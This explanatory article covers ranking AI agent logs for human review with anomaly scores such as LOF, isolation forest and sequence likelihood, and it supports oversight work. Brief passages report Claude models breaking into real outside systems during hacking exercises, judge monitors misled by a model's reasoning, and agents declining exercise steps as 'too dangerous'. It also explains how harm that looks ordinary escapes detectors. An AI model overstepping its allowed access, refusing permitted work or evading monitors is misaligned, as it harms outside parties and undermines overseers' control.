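# Using anomaly detection to choose which AI system logs people review

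## Why only a few AI system logs are read by people

Anomaly detection is a family of statistical methods for finding the items in a collection that differ from most of the others. Banks use it to find card payments that may be fraudulent, and network administrators use it to find traffic that may come from an intruder. For an AI system's logs, a program gives each item a higher score the more it differs from the rest, and a small team of people reads the items from the highest score down.

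The team needs to decide which logs to read first because nobody could read them all. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal. It can run for hours and leave a log of every step, and a large company may run tens of thousands of agents at once. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people read about 50 of them.

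### What the logs hold

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of these logs into inputs, outputs, exchanges with the environment, and metadata. The inputs are the user's messages and the operator's standing instructions. The outputs include the replies, any reasoning text the model writes before replying, and its tool calls (commands that search the web, edit a file or send an email). The log also records whatever the tools return. Metadata covers timestamps, error codes and the number of tokens, the word fragments that models process. An agent that works in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, may also leave a list of file operations and network requests.

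A record is an item that a detector scores, such as a prompt, a tool call or a whole session. A session is everything from the start to the end of one conversation or agent task.

Many logs hold much less than that full list. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, has drafted a format for calls to language models. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires the type of operation and the provider's name, and recommends the token counts and the reason the model stopped writing. Prompts, replies and standing instructions are logged only if the operator opts in, and the draft warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. An operator who never opts in has only counts and labels. A score based on those could flag a session with a huge token count, but it could not detect a request for help with a poison in a session of ordinary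 length.

*A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) reports that every agent adds a substantial volume of data, yet agent systems have poorer logs and metrics than conventional networked software. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. Keeping every model call and reasoning step would cost too much, and several companies hold the data without sharing it. Even where logs exist, it may be nobody's job to read them. In 2026 the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic to ask whether anyone had collected the network logs of certain test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

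### Why people still read some of them

Software can do the first pass, and at these volumes it has to. People still review what it flags, partly because a flag seldom settles whether the agent did something wrong. In the bank example, an agent turns down an applicant and a monitor flags the session as a possible breach of the rules. Someone who knows lending still has to judge whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory.

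People who read logs also learn what the software should look for and what it misses. Dubois and colleagues read some low-scoring transcripts by hand to find out why models did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises. They found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous", and then searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but further reading turned up clear refusals that contained none of those words. Without reading transcripts, they would have had no reason to search for refusals and no way to tell that the search was missing some.

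*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automated handling for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for those that are irreversible, high-impact or novel. It also advises organisations to set a maximum load per reviewer for each period, and to slow the system down, pause some agents or hire more people when the load exceeds it. The review budget, *k*, is the total of these limits across the team, measured as the number of records reviewers can read in a period, usually a day. If a session takes ten minutes to read, a budget of 200 sessions a day requires four or five people working full time. Reading a million sessions a day at the same pace would take more than 20,000 people.

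### Ways to choose what to read

The simplest method is a random audit, in which software picks records at random and reviewers read each one. Since every record has the same chance of selection, the share of harmful records in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the base rate, the share of all records that are harmful. No other method gives an unbiased estimate. Dubois and colleagues suggest some deliberate exceptions to random selection, such as picking extra records on rare but important topics, or from agent runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps.

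Fixed rules match each record against patterns written in advance, such as a keyword, a forbidden web address or a limit on file deletions. Rules are easy to run and explain, but they fail in the same way as the search for "sorry". A classifier trained on known harms instead learns its patterns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. It handles varied wording better than rules do, but it needs those labelled examples. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) note in their survey, *Anomaly Detection*, that accurate and representative labels are often prohibitively expensive, that labels for abnormal behaviour are harder to get than labels for normal behaviour, and that new types of anomaly arise that have no labelled examples.

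A judge model is a language model that reads a record under written instructions and rates or flags it. It can recognize paraphrases and follow a long chain of events, but it requires a model call for every record. Dubois and colleagues describe such judges as promising for some signals, including explicit signs of cheating, and say that they work best when people check them. Judges can also miss serious incidents. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises whose instructions described a simulation. New monitors that the company tried on those transcripts missed the incident that worried it most, because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

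All of these targeted methods need a description of the harm, whether as a pattern, a set of examples or a written instruction, but an anomaly score does not. A program computes the score by comparing a record with a baseline, the past records that define what counts as normal, and the score is higher the less the record resembles them. This distinction is an old one in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) separates "policy detection", which relies on a definition of undesirable behaviour set in advance, from anomaly detection, which treats everything unusual as suspect. Anomaly detection could be useful for AI logs because people keep finding new uses for these systems, and it may give a high score to a kind of misuse that nobody has named, but only if that misuse looks different from ordinary traffic in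 the features that the log records.

A team can combine several methods. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a design in which rules, statistical tests and judge models all feed one triage step, which ranks failures by severity, probability and exposure. According to the paper, without such a ranking analysts spend as much effort on a trivial anomaly as on a critical failure.

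### One million sessions, twenty of them harmful

Suppose an assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions a day and 20 of them are harmful, a base rate of one in 50,000. Reviewers can read only 200 of those sessions.

Two measures describe how well a ranking serves reviewers. Precision at *k* is the share of the *k* top-ranked records that are harmful. Recall at *k* is the share of all harmful records that are among those *k*. If the top 200 contain 18 of the 20 harmful sessions, precision at 200 is 18/200, or 9%, and recall at 200 is 18/20, or 90%. Even a perfect ranking would reach a precision of only 10% here, because there are only 20 harmful sessions. Low precision in this setting therefore doesn't mean the ranking is poor, and recall is the more informative measure.

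If 20 of a day's 1,000,000 sessions are harmful and reviewers read 200 at random, they find on average 200 × 20 / 1,000,000 = 0.004 harmful sessions a day, or one every 250 days. A random audit is also a poor way to measure the base rate in the short run. After a month, reviewers have read 6,000 sessions and most likely found no harmful ones. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, finding none in 6,000 random sessions rules out, at 95% confidence, a base rate above about 3/6,000, or 0.05%. A rate of 0.05% would mean 500 harmful sessions a day, 25 times the true number.

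Most people would call a detector good if it caught 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Here, it would produce 18 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. Reviewers have time for 200 of these alerts, and if they chose them at random, they would find 0.36 harmful sessions a day on average. That is 90 times as many as the random audit finds, but it still misses more than 98% of harmful sessions.

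| How reviewers choose 200 sessions | Sessions to choose from | Harmful sessions found per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | 1,000,000 | 0.004 |
| At random among alerts, 1% false-alarm rate | about 10,018 | 0.36 |
| At random among alerts, 0.1% false-alarm rate | about 1,018 | 3.5 |
| Every alert, 0.018% false-alarm rate | 200 | 18 |

To keep alerts within the budget, the detector can raise at most 182 false alarms among 999,980 harmless sessions, a rate of about 0.02%.

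The argument is Axelsson's. He took it from Bayes' theorem, which gives the chance that an alert is true. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of harmful records that the detector catches and *f* for the share of harmless records that it wrongly flags:

P(harmful | alert) = *b d* / (*b d* + (1 − *b*) *f*)

When *b* is 0.00002, the first term in the denominator is tiny whatever the value of *d*, so the result depends mainly on *f*. People tend to overlook this, which is the "base-rate fallacy" of the title. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

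His computer network had the same proportions as the assistant above, with 1,000,000 log entries a day, two intrusions that leave ten entries each, and one security officer who has other duties. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it detected only 70% of intrusion entries, 58% of its alarms would still be true. At 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% of alarms are true, and he expected the officer to stop caring about them.

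Axelsson assumed these numbers for illustration and called them subjective. He also relied on belief, not measurement, for what the officer would tolerate. His standard is stricter than a review budget requires. He wanted most alarms to be true so that the officer would keep taking them seriously, whereas a team hired to read 200 sessions a day expects most of them to be harmless. Reviewers may still lose attention over 182 harmless sessions, and they do make mistakes. The dependence on *f* holds under either standard.

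The base rate of serious incidents can be very low. After the four incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from evaluations and training rather than from customers. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%. People reading 200 a day would need about 126 years to review those, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. That is one run in about 69 million transcripts, though a search for milder harms would surely have returned more.

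### Why a ranking suits a fixed budget

Chandola and colleagues point out that a method that outputs scores gives the analyst a ranked list, from which the analyst can either take the top few or set a cutoff. With a fixed cutoff, the number of alerts varies with traffic. If traffic doubles, the detector in the example raises 20,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and the reviewers still read only 200. If they take the top 200 instead, the cutoff becomes the score of the 200th log and changes as the scores do.

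The ranking also keeps information that an alarm discards. Two detectors could each place 18 harmful sessions among their 10,018 highest scores, one spreading them evenly through that range and the other putting them all in the top 200. As alarms set at that threshold, they would have identical detection and false-alarm rates. But reviewers who read the top 200 sessions each day would find an average of 0.36 harmful sessions a day with the first detector and 18 with the second. What the team finds that day depends only on which sessions receive the highest 0.02% of scores. Axelsson made the same point with a curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, which must rise very steeply from zero for a detector to be usable.

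Alarms also work poorly when one incident sets off more flags than staff can review. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at a company whose staff can process about 50 a week. Clearing the queue would take 100 weeks, and the agents that caused the flags might still be running. A ranked list would at least let staff review the strangest of the 5,000 first.

A ranking also has drawbacks. It returns 200 sessions whether none are harmful that day or 2,000 are, so the team can't use its length to judge how many sessions are harmful. A daily list also arrives after the sessions have ended, so a team would still want an alarm for actions that somebody must stop before they finish.

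### Three forms of anomaly

Chandola and colleagues distinguish three forms, and the difference decides what a record has to contain.

A point anomaly is a single item that differs from all the rest, like a card payment far larger than the cardholder usually makes. In agent logs, it could be a coding session with 4,000 tool calls on a system where most sessions have fewer than 100.

A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its context. The survey's example is a shopper who spends $1,000 in Christmas week every year and then spends $1,000 in a week in July. Similarly, opening the payroll file is normal for an agent preparing the monthly salaries, but it is a contextual anomaly if the same agent does it while correcting a spelling mistake on the company website. A detector that scores tool calls without information about the task can't tell the two apart.

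A collective anomaly is an unusual combination of items that are each ordinary. For example, an agent might read a configuration file that contains passwords, compress a folder, and upload an archive to an outside address. Developers' agents routinely do each of these things, but doing all three in that order within five minutes looks like theft. Scoring each tool call separately would flag none of the steps, so the system has to score whole sessions, using features that preserve some information about the order of the steps.

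According to the survey, most research deals with point anomalies. Supplying the context as extra features can turn a contextual problem into a point problem. Collective anomalies need quite different techniques, which is a problem for agent logs because each session is a sequence of related steps.

### Unusual and harmful are different properties

An anomaly score measures how rare a record is relative to the baseline, but reviewers want to find harm. People use the method because rarity and harm overlap, though the overlap is only partial.

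Plenty of unusual sessions are harmless. For example, a user may write in a language that few other users speak, or a damaged spreadsheet may cause an agent to repeat the same failed step 3,000 times. Chandola and colleagues call this kind of data noise. It doesn't interest the analyst, tends to resemble real anomalies, and is hard to remove. Their definition of an anomaly assumes that the analyst will find it interesting, which a formula can't determine by comparing records.

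Harmful sessions that look normal are a worse problem than harmless ones that look unusual, because reviewers never see them. For example, a fraudster might ask an assistant for a polite email reminding a customer of an unpaid invoice. The invoice is fake, but the session looks like thousands of honest ones from the same morning. Chandola and colleagues warn that malicious people adapt so that their actions appear normal. Harmful conduct can also look normal without any adaptation if it is routine for the setting. In Anthropic's four incidents, models doing hacking exercises caused harm because their targets were real. Scanning a machine and stealing its credentials is the assigned task in such exercises, so much of what the models did would probably have looked ordinary next to other transcripts of them.

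Anomaly detection can also miss harm that is common, because methods that learn without labels assume that normal records far outnumber anomalies. If a thousand accounts run the same scam through the same assistant every day, their similar sessions eventually become part of the baseline.

Both mismatches worsen the figures for the million sessions, which assumed that the detector caught 90% of harmful sessions. If half of the 20 harmful sessions look like everyday traffic, an anomaly score will rank about ten of them no higher than chance would, and recall at 200 will stay near 50% at best, however well the score is computed. If one harmless session in a thousand is stranger than the harmful ones, the day's log contains 1,000 of them, five times as many as the 200 places can hold.

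## How density and distance scores rank log records

Whether a session looks strange depends on what a program measures about it. The program calculates anomaly scores from numbers, but a log is mostly text, so someone first has to choose the features, which are the quantities that represent each record.

### Turning a session into numbers

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake on a company website, and the agent makes five tool calls in about three minutes. It searches for the misspelled word, reads the web page, reads the payroll file, edits the page, and uploads 2 MB to an outside address. A reviewer would want to see the records of the payroll read and the upload.

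| Representation | What the session becomes | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event counts | search 1, read 2, edit 1, upload 1 | How often the agent used each tool | The order, the file names, the address |
| Log templates | search WORD, read FILE, read FILE, edit FILE, upload FILE to ADDRESS | The order of the steps | Whatever the capitals replace |
| Timing and volume | 5 calls, 190 seconds, 2 MB sent | The size of the upload, the pace of the work | What the agent sent, and to whom |
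| Text embedding | A few hundred numbers | The subject matter, such as websites and payroll | Exact names and numbers, much of the order |

Event counts take the least computation of these. They are the same for this session as for one in which the agent read two web pages and uploaded the corrected one to the company's own server.

Log templates come from work on ordinary software. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) used the term "log key" for the fixed text of the print statement that produced a log line, with the variable parts blanked out. It also kept the blanked-out values and the time since the previous line, because some faults show up only in those. A program has a fixed number of print statements and so a fixed number of templates. An agent can write a command that nobody has typed before, so whoever defines its templates has to decide how much to blank out. The template "read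 FILE" would hide the fact that an agent read the payroll file, but keeping full file names would make almost every record unique. A template in between, such as "read FINANCE FILE", works only if someone thought of finance files in advance.

Embeddings don't require such a list. In December 2025, the software company Red Hat presented Cordon, an open-source tool that embeds short windows of log text and looks for windows unlike the rest. "Connection timeout after 30 seconds" and "Request timed out: no response" share hardly any words, but they get similar embeddings. Cordon's default embedding model accepts at most 256 tokens, so each window is typically only four lines long, and an agent session can fill hundreds of them. Averaging them into a single embedding would hide one odd window among 500 ordinary ones. Scoring each window and keeping the session's highest score avoids this, but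 gives long sessions more chances of a high score.

Features also have different units, so in a straight-line distance over raw values, a difference of 5,000 bytes outweighs a difference of 4,000 tool calls. People usually correct for this by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. For counts that range from one to many thousands, they often take logarithms first. Either step changes which sessions rank highest.

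### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The simplest score is the distance from a record to its *m*-th nearest neighbour in the baseline, where *m* is a small number that the team chooses. (Papers usually call it *k*.)

score(*x*) = distance from *x* to its *m*-th nearest neighbour

Suppose five sessions have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 tool calls, and *m* is 2. The session with 10 calls has nearest neighbours with 4 and 3 calls, so its score is 10 − 3 = 7. The other four sessions score 2, 1, 1 and 2.

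In their 2000 paper *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues describe ranking by distance as an extension of a yes-or-no rule by Knorr and Ng. Under that rule, a record is an outlier if at least a set percentage of all records lie farther from it than a set distance. Ranking removes the cutoff, which suits a fixed review budget.

Cordon uses a variant that averages the distances to the five nearest windows. It measures cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and equals zero when they point the same way. A window with no close match anywhere in the log gets a high score. But if the same critical error appears 500 times, each copy has hundreds of near-perfect matches and scores as normal, a limitation that Red Hat acknowledges. Six identical harmful requests in an assistant's logs would all score zero with *m* at 5, because each has five identical neighbours.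 Raising *m* to 50 would give these requests high scores, but it would also give high scores to every legitimate customer with a few dozen sessions of the same unusual kind.

These scores require a lot of computation for large sets of logs. Comparing each of 1,000,000 sessions with every other takes about 500 billion distance calculations. Programs avoid most of these calculations by comparing each session with only a sample of the baseline, or by using an index that finds probable neighbours without checking every record. A rare but normal kind of session may have no match in a small sample, though, and so look strange.

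### Densities and histograms

A kernel density estimate uses distances to estimate how crowded each region is. The program places a small bump over every baseline record and adds up the bumps.

*f*(*x*) = (1 / (*n* *h*^*d*)) × Σ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h*)

score(*x*) = −log *f*(*x*)

Here *n* is the number of baseline records, *d* the number of features, *K* the shape of the bump (usually a bell curve) and *h* its width. The negative logarithm gives records in sparse regions high scores. If a record is in the baseline, the program should leave out that record's own bump, which would raise the estimated density even around an isolated session. With natural logarithms and *h* at 1, the session with 3 tool calls scores 2.0 and the one with 10 scores 20.3. With *h* at 5, they score 2.7 and 3.6. The order is the same but the gap is much smaller, and on real logs a change of width can also reorder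 the list. Each score sums over the whole baseline, so it takes about as much computation as the neighbour distances.

A Gaussian mixture replaces the million small bumps with perhaps a few dozen large ones, each with its own centre μⱼ, spread Σⱼ and weight *w*ⱼ:

*p*(*x*) = Σ *w*ⱼ *N*(*x*; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

*N* is the bell curve in several dimensions, and the score is again minus the logarithm of *p*. Once a program has fitted the mixture, it scores a new session with a few dozen evaluations. The mixture suits logs that fall into kinds, such as coding, translation and customer service, because a session that fits none of them gets a high score. Somebody has to choose the number of curves, though, and if there are too many, one may fit a small cluster of near-identical scams and give them low scores. *RIFT* (Szalai and Horváth, 2026) describes another method, CBLOF, which by contrast sorts records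 into clusters and raises the score of any record in a small cluster or far from a large one.

Using only one bell curve gives the Mahalanobis distance:

*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

Mahalanobis distance is a session's distance from the mean μ, corrected by the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how the features vary together. Suppose that tool calls and output tokens usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A session two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. A session two above on tool calls and two below on tokens has a distance of 8.9. Two standard deviations is unremarkable for either feature alone, so rules that check one feature at a time would pass both sessions. With 20 features, the calculation takes only a few hundred multiplications per session.

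The distance assumes that normal sessions form a single oval cloud, which is unlikely for an assistant with many uses. Extreme records also stretch the cloud, which can make them look less unusual. The five sessions have a mean of 4 tool calls and a standard deviation of 3.5, so the session with 10 calls is only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean. If the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the other four sessions alone, it is 5.8 standard deviations away. A team can reduce this effect by fitting the curve to a baseline from which reviewers have removed known incidents, or by using estimates of the centre and spread that a few extreme values can't move far.

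The histogram-based outlier score, HBOS, ignores how features vary together. A program draws up a histogram for each feature, looks up the share *p*ⱼ of baseline records in the same bar as the new record, and adds the results:

score(*x*) = Σ log(1 / *p*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ))

Scoring takes one lookup per feature, so HBOS can handle very large logs. It works well for point anomalies, such as a session with 4,000 tool calls, but badly for unusual combinations. Suppose 5% of sessions open a payroll file, 5% edit the company website, and one in a million does both. For a session that does both, the two features add 2 × log 20 = 6.0 to the score, the same as a single value found in one of every 400 sessions. A score based on how rarely the two occur together would add log 1,000,000, or 13.8.

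Szalai and Horváth mention several methods related to HBOS. ECOD uses each feature's cumulative distribution, the share of records at or below each value, so nobody has to choose the width of histogram bars. COPOD does something similar with copulas, functions that join the distributions of single features. LODA builds its histograms on random mixtures of the features, which lets it detect some of the unusual combinations that HBOS misses.

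### Local outlier factor

All the scores so far except the mixture apply the same standard of density to the whole log. The local outlier factor (LOF) instead compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours. Breunig and colleagues define it in three steps.

reach(*p*, *o*) = the larger of *o*'s distance to its own *m*-th neighbour and the distance from *p* to *o*

density(*p*) = 1 / (average of reach(*p*, *o*) over *p*'s *m* nearest neighbours *o*)

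LOF(*p*) = (average density of *p*'s neighbours) / density(*p*)

The first step, the "reachability distance", rounds up very short distances. Without it, two records that happened to be very close together would produce an enormous density.

The densities of the five sessions with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 tool calls are easy to work out by hand when *m* is 2. The neighbours of the session with 3 calls are the sessions with 2 and 4 calls. Their own second-nearest neighbours are 1 and 2 calls away respectively, so the reachability distances are 1 and 2. These average 1.5, which gives a density of 1/1.5 = 0.667. The sessions with 1, 2 and 4 calls also have a density of 0.667. The neighbours of the session with 10 calls are the sessions with 4 and 3 calls, at reachability distances of 6 and 7. These average 6.5, which gives a density of 0.154.

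LOF(3) = 0.667 / 0.667 = 1.00

LOF(10) = 0.667 / 0.154 = 4.33

Breunig and colleagues prove that a record deep inside a cluster has a LOF score close to 1, however dense or sparse the cluster is. This is the reason to use LOF on a service with many kinds of customer. For example, one customer's billing agent might make 20, 21, 22 or 23 tool calls per session, while another customer's researchers run sessions of 100, 120, 140 and 160 calls. If the billing agent makes 30 calls one day, that session's second-nearest neighbour is 8 calls away. The research sessions' second-nearest neighbours are 20 to 40 calls away, so a distance ranking wrongly treats all four ordinary research sessions as more unusual. A kernel density with a width of 10 makes the same mistake, because it estimates that the area around the odd billing session is 10 to 20 times as dense as the areas around the research sessions.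 LOF gives every research session 1.00 and the odd billing session 5.00, because that session's neighbours are much closer to one another than it is to them.

No cutoff distance would have fixed the yes-or-no distance rule. Breunig and colleagues show this with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a stray point just outside the tight one. A short cutoff that flags the stray point also flags all 400 points in the loose cluster. A longer cutoff flags the stray point only if it also flags many of those 400.

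LOF compares a session with the sessions nearest to it and does not use customer names. If the billing agent had made 130 calls, its session would have been close to the research sessions and scored as ordinary. To catch such a session, a team has to keep a separate baseline for each customer or add a feature such as the difference from that customer's usual call count.

The choice of *m* determines how large a group of odd sessions can be before its members score as normal. Breunig and colleagues found that scores fluctuate too much below 10 neighbours, and that a minimum of 10 to 20 worked well for most of their data. In one data set with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points, members of the 10-point group stood out strongly with *m* between 10 and 35, while those of the 35-point group began to stand out only at 45. They suggest computing LOF over a range of *m* values and ranking each record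 by its maximum score. Automated traffic can produce exact duplicates, and a record with at least *m* of them has infinite density, so the program has to count neighbours at distinct positions, as Breunig and colleagues propose. Once the neighbours are found, computing the scores takes only a little arithmetic.

### Isolation forest

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, relies on the idea that a few random cuts will separate an unusual record from the rest. It doesn't calculate distances or densities. A program draws a small random sample of the baseline, picks a feature at random, and cuts the sample at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values. It then cuts each part again in the same way, until every record is alone or the tree of cuts reaches a depth limit. The number of cuts on the way to a record is its path length *h*, which the program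 averages over many trees. By default, *IsolationForest* in Weka, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, grows 100 trees from 256 records each.

score(*x*) = 2^(−E[*h*(*x*)] / *c*(*n*))

*c*(*n*) = 2*H*(*n* − 1) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*

E[*h*(*x*)] is the average path length, *n* is the sample size, and *c*(*n*) is the expected path length in a random tree of that size. *H*(*i*) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*i*, which *Hybrid Isolation Forest* (2017) approximates as ln *i* + 0.5772. With samples of 256, *c* is about 10.24. A session that takes four cuts on average to isolate scores 2^(−4/10.24) = 0.76, and one that takes 10.24 cuts scores exactly 0.5. If a tree reaches its depth limit before separating several records, the program adds an estimate of the remaining cuts to their path length. *Why Are You Weird?* (2021) gives this estimate as 2*H*(*i*) − 2 for *i* records, or about 3.9 cuts for a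 group of ten.

For a single feature, the average path can be calculated without growing any trees. Szalai and Horváth cite an exact formula for the average over infinitely many trees, each grown on the full data with no depth limit, and explain it geometrically. Each gap between neighbouring records adds its length divided by the distance from the scored record to the gap's far end, which is how large the gap looks from that record. For the session with 10 tool calls, the wide gap next to it adds 6/6 and the three small gaps beyond add 1/7, 1/8 and 1/9, so the path is 1.38. Since *c*(5) is 2.57, its score is 0.69. The session with 3 calls has short gaps on both sides, which look large because they are so close, so its path is 3.36 and its score is 0.40.

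In the two-customer example, isolation forest's ranking under the same formula falls between the distance ranking and LOF's. The research session with 160 calls has the shortest path, 2.4, because it is at the end of the range. The odd billing session has the second shortest, 2.9.

Isolation forest builds each tree from a small sample, which helps it detect groups of similar anomalies. If 40 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful and nearly identical, a sample of 256 has about a 1% chance of containing any of them, so almost every tree scores each one as if the other 39 didn't exist. LOF with 20 neighbours would compare the 40 only with each other and give them all scores of about 1, which is typical of normal records. Isolation forest is also fast, since scoring a million sessions with 100 trees takes roughly a billion simple comparisons and no distance calculations. Changing a feature's units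 doesn't affect the scores.

Pelletier (2024) proved in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that the method is effective at detecting geometrically isolated points. However, each cut uses only one feature, which suits extreme values better than unusual combinations of values. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024) lists many variants, including Extended Isolation Forest, which changes how the program cuts the data.

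Isolation forest makes its cuts at random, so two runs on the same log can put different sessions in the 200th and last place on the reviewers' list. Szalai and Horváth propose a replacement without random cuts that joins all records into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects everything. To score a record, it adds up how large each link looks from that record. The full version always returns the same ranking for the same log but is impractical for logs much larger than 10,000 records. A version for larger logs builds many small trees from random samples, and its scores varied much less between runs than isolation forest's.

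### The likelihood of a sequence

Event counts miss a collective anomaly, such as a theft in which an agent reads a configuration file, compresses a folder and uploads an archive, because they don't record the order of the steps. A program needs a model of which event usually follows which to detect an unusual order.

Du and colleagues treated a log as a language in which each template is a word. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and retains information from earlier items, on logs from normal operation. Given the most recent events, the network returns a probability for every possible next event. DeepLog flags the event that actually follows unless it is among the *g* most probable. It has to allow several candidates because more than one event can normally come next. After an attempt to connect to a server, for instance, the next log entry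 may record either a connection or a wait.

A flag of this kind gives no ranking, but the probabilities behind it do. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, which adds up how improbable each event was given those before it:

score = −Σ log P(*e*ₜ | *e*₁, …, *e*ₜ₋₁)

*Recurrent Neural Network Language Models for Open Vocabulary Event-Level Cyber Anomaly Detection* (2017) applied this score to the words within single log lines. One version adds a second network that follows each user's sequence of lines, so the same command can be ordinary for one user and surprising for another. *Recurrent Neural Network Attention Mechanisms for Interpretable System Log Anomaly Detection* (2018) built on that work and noted that the quantity the network learns to minimize in training is also the anomaly score, so no separate scoring step is needed.

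Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to reading a configuration file, 0.01 to compressing a folder next, and 0.02 to uploading after that. The score for this sequence is −log(0.2 × 0.01 × 0.02) = 10.1. Reading a source file, editing it and running a test, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, scores 2.8.

The sum grows with session length, so a session of 300 ordinary events, each with a probability of 0.5, scores 208 and would rank far above the theft. Dividing by the number of events fixes this, but then a theft inside a long session barely changes the score. Adding the three suspicious events to the 300 ordinary ones raises the average only from 0.69 to 0.72. The highest total over any short run of events is probably a better score for agent logs. For runs of three, that total is 10.1 with the theft and 2.1 without it.

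A record's score also depends on how much history the model uses. Du and colleagues give the example of two tasks that share a middle section, in which event 54 leads to event 57. After those two events, event 18 follows 80% of the time and event 56 follows 20% of the time. If the model also uses the event before them, it can tell the tasks apart, because the first always continues with 18 and the second with 56. Suppose a session starts like the first task but ends like the second. With the shorter history, its last step scores only 1.6. With the longer history, that step has a probability of zero and an infinite score. To avoid infinite scores, programs usually give unseen events a small minimum probability.

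Simple counts can supply such probabilities. Du and colleagues use them as a baseline method, calculating how often an event came next out of all the times a given run of events occurred. A neural network can use longer histories and better handle tasks whose events interleave. DeepLog also has a separate network for each template that predicts the values and the time elapsed. It flags a line if the prediction error is larger than the errors on normal data, so it can catch a familiar sequence that runs far too slowly.

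The method suits agents less well than ordinary software. The order of events in ordinary software follows from its source code, but an agent given the same task twice may take different steps. More of an agent's normal steps will therefore be improbable, which makes a harmful sequence harder to distinguish from normal behavior.

### Putting several scores on one scale

Since the scores respond to different things, a team may want to combine several of them. The five sessions show why it can't just add the scores up.

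| Score | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls | 10 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to second neighbour | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Kernel density, width 1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 20.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| LOF, two neighbours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.33 |
| Isolation forest | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.69 |

If the raw scores were simply added together, kernel density would determine nearly all of the ranking and isolation forest none of it. The methods give the session with 10 calls the same rank but differ on the rest. Mahalanobis distance ranks the session with 4 calls as the least unusual, because 4 is the mean, while neighbour distance ranks it as tied for second most unusual. Even raw scores from the same method aren't comparable across data sets. In Breunig and colleagues' data on ice-hockey players, the top outlier on one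 set of statistics had a LOF of 2.4, whereas outliers among their television images reached 7.

Rescaling each detector's scores to run from 0 to 1 is simple, but a single extreme session then pushes all the others towards zero. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation works better when scores have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but LOF scores rarely do. Ranks are the safest option. For each detector, the program replaces a session's score with the share of sessions that score at least as high, so the 10th of 1,000,000 gets 0.00001 whatever the original units were. However, ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, so the top session gets the same value whether it is far ahead of the second or barely ahead.

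The team still has to decide how to merge the ranks. Suppose session A ranks 10th on sequence likelihood and 500,000th on volume, and session B ranks 20,000th on both. Average rank puts B first, at 20,000 against about 250,000. Best rank puts A first, as does adding up −log of the shares, which gives A 12.2 and B 7.8. When reviewers can read only 200 sessions, averaging would keep a theft that looks ordinary in volume off the list, even if the sequence detector ranked it near the top. Similarly, Breunig and colleagues chose the maximum over different values of *m* because the minimum can erase an outlier completely and the mean can dilute it.

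Taking the best rank gives each detector a similar share of the review places, even one that finds only broken spreadsheets. With four detectors and 200 places, each fills about 50. Adding logarithms counts the same evidence twice if two detectors are nearly the same, such as LOF and neighbour distance on the same features. Combining detectors that use different representations, such as event order, volume and text, makes more sense.

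### Tracing a score to the features behind it

A reviewer who opens a session of several thousand lines needs to know where to look, and some scores provide that information. HBOS is a sum over features, so the program can list the largest terms, such as "tool calls: 1 session in 50,000". Squared straight-line distance is also a sum over features, so for neighbour distances and LOF the program can show the flagged session next to the nearest ordinary ones and list the features on which they differ most. For an isolation forest, the program can count how often each feature was used in the cuts that isolated the session early.

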